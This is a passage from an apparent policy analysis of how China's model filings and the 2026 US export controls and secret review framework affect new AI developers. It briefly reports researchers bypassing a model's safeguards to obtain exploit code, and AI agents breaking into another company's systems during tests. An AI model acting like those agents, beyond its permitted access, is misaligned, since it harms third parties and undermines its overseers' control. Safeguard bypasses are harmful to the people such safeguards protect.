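China's system is harsher than most American proposals in that it has no exemption for small companies or small models. A startup that fine-tunes a small model for a public chatbot needs a full filing in China, but it would not need a frontier license if the threshold were 10^25 FLOP.

The Chinese test has little to do with the dangers that a frontier license would be meant to prevent. TC260-003 warns companies about AI that can deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass rate for these abilities, and the requirements of the 2025 standard omit the warning. An American agency that tried to test frontier models for these abilities would face much more uncertainty about what counts as safe than Chinese regulators do with their current test.

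A refusal also harms a developer less in China. The developer keeps its model and can retrain it to answer sensitive questions differently, which is much cheaper than training a new one. In the meantime, it can use the model for its own work. If Newco were refused a license under a strict American system, it could lose all of these options.

Chinese officials also want companies to pass. The same Measures that require a filing also call for the state to encourage innovation, share computing resources and open up public data. Shanghai offers AI companies vouchers that pay part of the cost of renting chips, using other companies' models and buying training data, according to a 2026 notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization. Cities also compete over their approvals. In January, the Beijing government (2026) boasted that the city ranked first in the country,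 with more than 200 filed models. Officials who get credit for each approval have a reason to help applicants, while an American safety agency would probably be blamed more for one dangerous model than praised for a hundred safe ones.

The Chinese rules also protect domestic developers from foreign ones. Article 20 lets the authorities block foreign services that do not comply, and TC260-003 requires a company that builds on someone else's model to choose one that has completed a filing. Apple's need for Chinese partners shows how this can bring customers to companies like Alibaba and Baidu. A larger market can support more developers, so the system may have increased the number of Chinese ones even though it slowed each launch. An American license open to foreign companies on equal terms would not have that effect.

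## US government control of model releases in 2026 without a licensing law

Unlike China, the United States has no law requiring companies to get approval before releasing an AI model. But in the summer of 2026, the Trump administration decided when the public could use the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using a voluntary review and binding export controls. There is no evidence that this has kept a new company out of frontier development, but a company without contacts in Washington would probably find this system harder to prepare for than a license with published requirements.

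### From the June order to the September accord

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, which set off a debate in the administration about vetting models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) check new models before release, as MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* reports. Some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press.

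President Trump canceled one version of an executive order in May, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness, and signed a narrower one on June 2. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits much of the narrowing to David Sacks, by then an outside adviser. He obtained a voluntary framework and a 30-day testing period, while others in the discussions wanted mandatory testing.

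The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. It also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

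On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman said the company had been planning an open launch. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The administration then cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and OpenAI released it broadly on July 9.

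Officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline but did not publish it. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for its release, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

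On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". It asks for four layers of control over frontier models, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
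- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

The accord creates no legal duties and gives the government no say over a release, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as a success for self-regulation. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If customers or lawmakers later adopt those standards, a new company will have to meet rules that six incumbents wrote.

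### Export controls behind a voluntary review

The June order sets no penalty for a developer that stays out of the review. But it leaves every agency's existing powers intact, and its disclaimer about licensing covers only the section that sets up the framework.

Commerce has not published its letter to Anthropic or explained its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs an export license for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but none before Anthropic's had covered every foreign national in the world.

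Reuters obtained the letter, and Kim (2026) relays the Reuters account in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

An export control can therefore act as a domestic ban on any AI service whose provider cannot tell foreigners from Americans. A company that sells only to a few businesses might be able to check every user, but one that runs a public chatbot probably could not.

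This gives a developer a strong reason to consult the government before launching, since Commerce could otherwise stop the model after customers have started to depend on it. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI accepted a limited launch because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but it cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, which began before Anthropic got its letter. Axios reports that by June 26 OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month.

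Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 even though it had worked with the US government and others in the weeks before launch to test the model's safeguards. A company with a standards-based license could at least cite the conditions it had met.

### What companies know about the framework

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate". A developer can ask whether its model is covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days.

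Under the order, those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government. News reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release, but the public might get the model only after the partners' stage. If that stage lasted as long as it did for GPT-5.6, the whole process would take about six weeks, close to the 45 days in Warner's September bill.

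The rest comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". Various officials would conduct the review, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with limited employee access.

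These details make the wait more burdensome. A developer that submits a nearly finished model has less of its own testing left to do while it waits, and it might not be able to use the model for its engineering work.

The largest companies know the most about the White House's AI framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, although a White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Accounts differ on who attended the August 4 meeting. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a variety of smaller companies. Two days later, a source told Nolan (2026), for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that only a handful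 of companies had attended. Stan also reports that the White House mostly left out smaller and open-source developers.

### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

The Center for American Progress thinks the steps taken in 2026 together amount to a licensing system, though it concedes that no single step created one. The president now determines what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump who co-wrote the case for regulating developers as companies, says the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it "backdoor" licensing. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes both.

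Lutnick's own words support the critics. When the controls ended, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

One argument against the label is that the executive order rules out a licensing requirement and sets no penalty for declining a review. The law firm Skadden makes this point but adds that a company that declines might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). OpenAI described its limited launch as a short-term step at the government's request and said that such a process should not become the "long-term default" (OpenAI, 2026, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*). The order against Anthropic also looked temporary from the start. Sacks wrote that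 the administration hoped the company would fix the problem and that Fable 5 would return as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026).

Each side is right about a different model. From June 12 to June 30, Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer Fable 5 to foreigners, which was a license requirement in the strict sense. No known law or order stopped OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone. The system as a whole is closer to blocking power, because a release is lawful until the government acts. But if the leading companies always wait for approval, the effect on their customers is much the same as under a deployment license.

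The difference matters more to an entrant. Newco, the hypothetical new company, could legally release its model even if the federal government never replied to it, but it would then risk receiving a letter from the Commerce Department.

### Security and competition

The security argument for vetting is that a model good at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. If the government and selected companies get the model first, they can repair important systems before criminals or hostile states use it. Officials also wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats from GPT-5.6, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes, which would make that head start more useful.

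The Anthropic case is a weak example of that argument. The directive followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

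The intervention produced a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Withdrawing a model over a narrow bypass is a very strict standard, because Anthropic thinks no developer can prevent all such bypasses. If that is right, nobody could release a frontier model if officials applied the standard to everyone, so they have to choose when to enforce it.

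Vetting releases also misses some dangers. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during tests that involved an unreleased model, and a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent that. The framework also leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry the US government most.

Critics concerned about competition object mainly to the secrecy. The groups that asked for the framework's release argue that it entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing its terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules. Smaller labs told Nolan they worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

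That last worry applies even to companies that the framework exempts. Apart from that worry, the exemption for open-weight models should help entrants. It also reverses the approach of the 2023 proposals, which were hardest on open release. A developer that publishes its weights could reach the frontier without a review, unless officials used another power against it. Companies with weaker models would probably be exempt too, so a closed developer would first face the burden just as it caught up with the leaders.

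### A company with no ties to Washington

Suppose Newco has trained a closed model that matches the best in the world, and none of its staff has ever dealt with a security agency.

| What Newco needs to know | With published license conditions | Under the 2026 process |
|---|---|---|
| Is its model covered? | It checks the threshold | It has to ask, because the threshold is classified |
| What must the model show? | It can test the model against the conditions | Officials have published no standard |
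| What if officials do nothing? | It cannot release the model | It can, but Commerce might stop it later |
| Who can be its first customers? | Anyone, once it has the license | Perhaps only companies that officials approve |
| How can it challenge a decision? | Through any appeal the law provides | The order gives it no rights to enforce |

Published conditions would help Newco most before training, when it could still change its plans or persuade investors that the model would qualify. Without them, Newco could pay for extensive tests of its safeguards but would not know whether officials cared about those tests. For example, OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. At $2 an hour, that is about $1.4 million, which Newco could easily afford.

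Negotiating also takes people and contacts. By the end of June, Anthropic had spent ten weeks working with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and national security agencies. On the day the controls ended, it promised the government early access to models, staff to work with evaluators, dedicated research teams and a "significant" amount of computing power. Some of this continued earlier work, and nobody has shown that the promises were a condition of release. If officials came to expect such promises from every developer, a company with few spare staff or chips would find them harder to keep. Levi and colleagues also advise developers to get security clearances for classified evaluations, which could be difficult for a startup with many foreign employees.

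Newco would also be less able to survive a mistake, because it would not have older models to sell in the meantime, whereas Anthropic had them while Fable 5 was unavailable. Amazon's report was enough to set off the directive, so an established company could badly damage a new one by reporting a minor flaw. There is no sign that Amazon, one of Anthropic's main partners, meant to harm the company.

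A published license could be worse for Newco than the government's informal process. If the license's conditions were vague and the agency had no deadline, Newco could wait much longer than any company did in 2026. The informal process has been fast so far, perhaps because the companies involved were famous and their customers complained immediately.

### Who has gone through the process

The best-documented cases all date from June and July, and they involve the three leading companies.

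| Model | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Withdrawn under export controls three days after launch | 19 days off the market |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Withdrawn at the same time | 14 days until some US organizations got it back |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | About a month of government previews, then a limited launch | 13 days until the broad launch |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Government access before its release in July | Not disclosed |

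These delays are short compared with the two to six months that a Chinese filing takes. The leading developers still released stronger models that autumn, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

No entrant is known to have gone through the process, and there is no public evidence that it has deterred one. Investors were still backing new companies that summer. Nvidia bought its stake in SSI in July, weeks after the order against Anthropic. In the week of the August White House meeting, four senior Google researchers, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, announced a startup called Discovery Loop. Nolan reports that it had seed money from several investors and computing from Google's parent company. But Discovery Loop plans to automate scientific experiments and may never train a frontier model. Its founders are also among the best-connected people in the industry, so their success is weak evidence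 that an unknown team could raise money.

The process was also only about six months old in early December, and building a frontier company takes longer than that. A founder who gave up on a closed model because the rules were secret, or who lost investors over the secrecy, would have had no reason to announce it.
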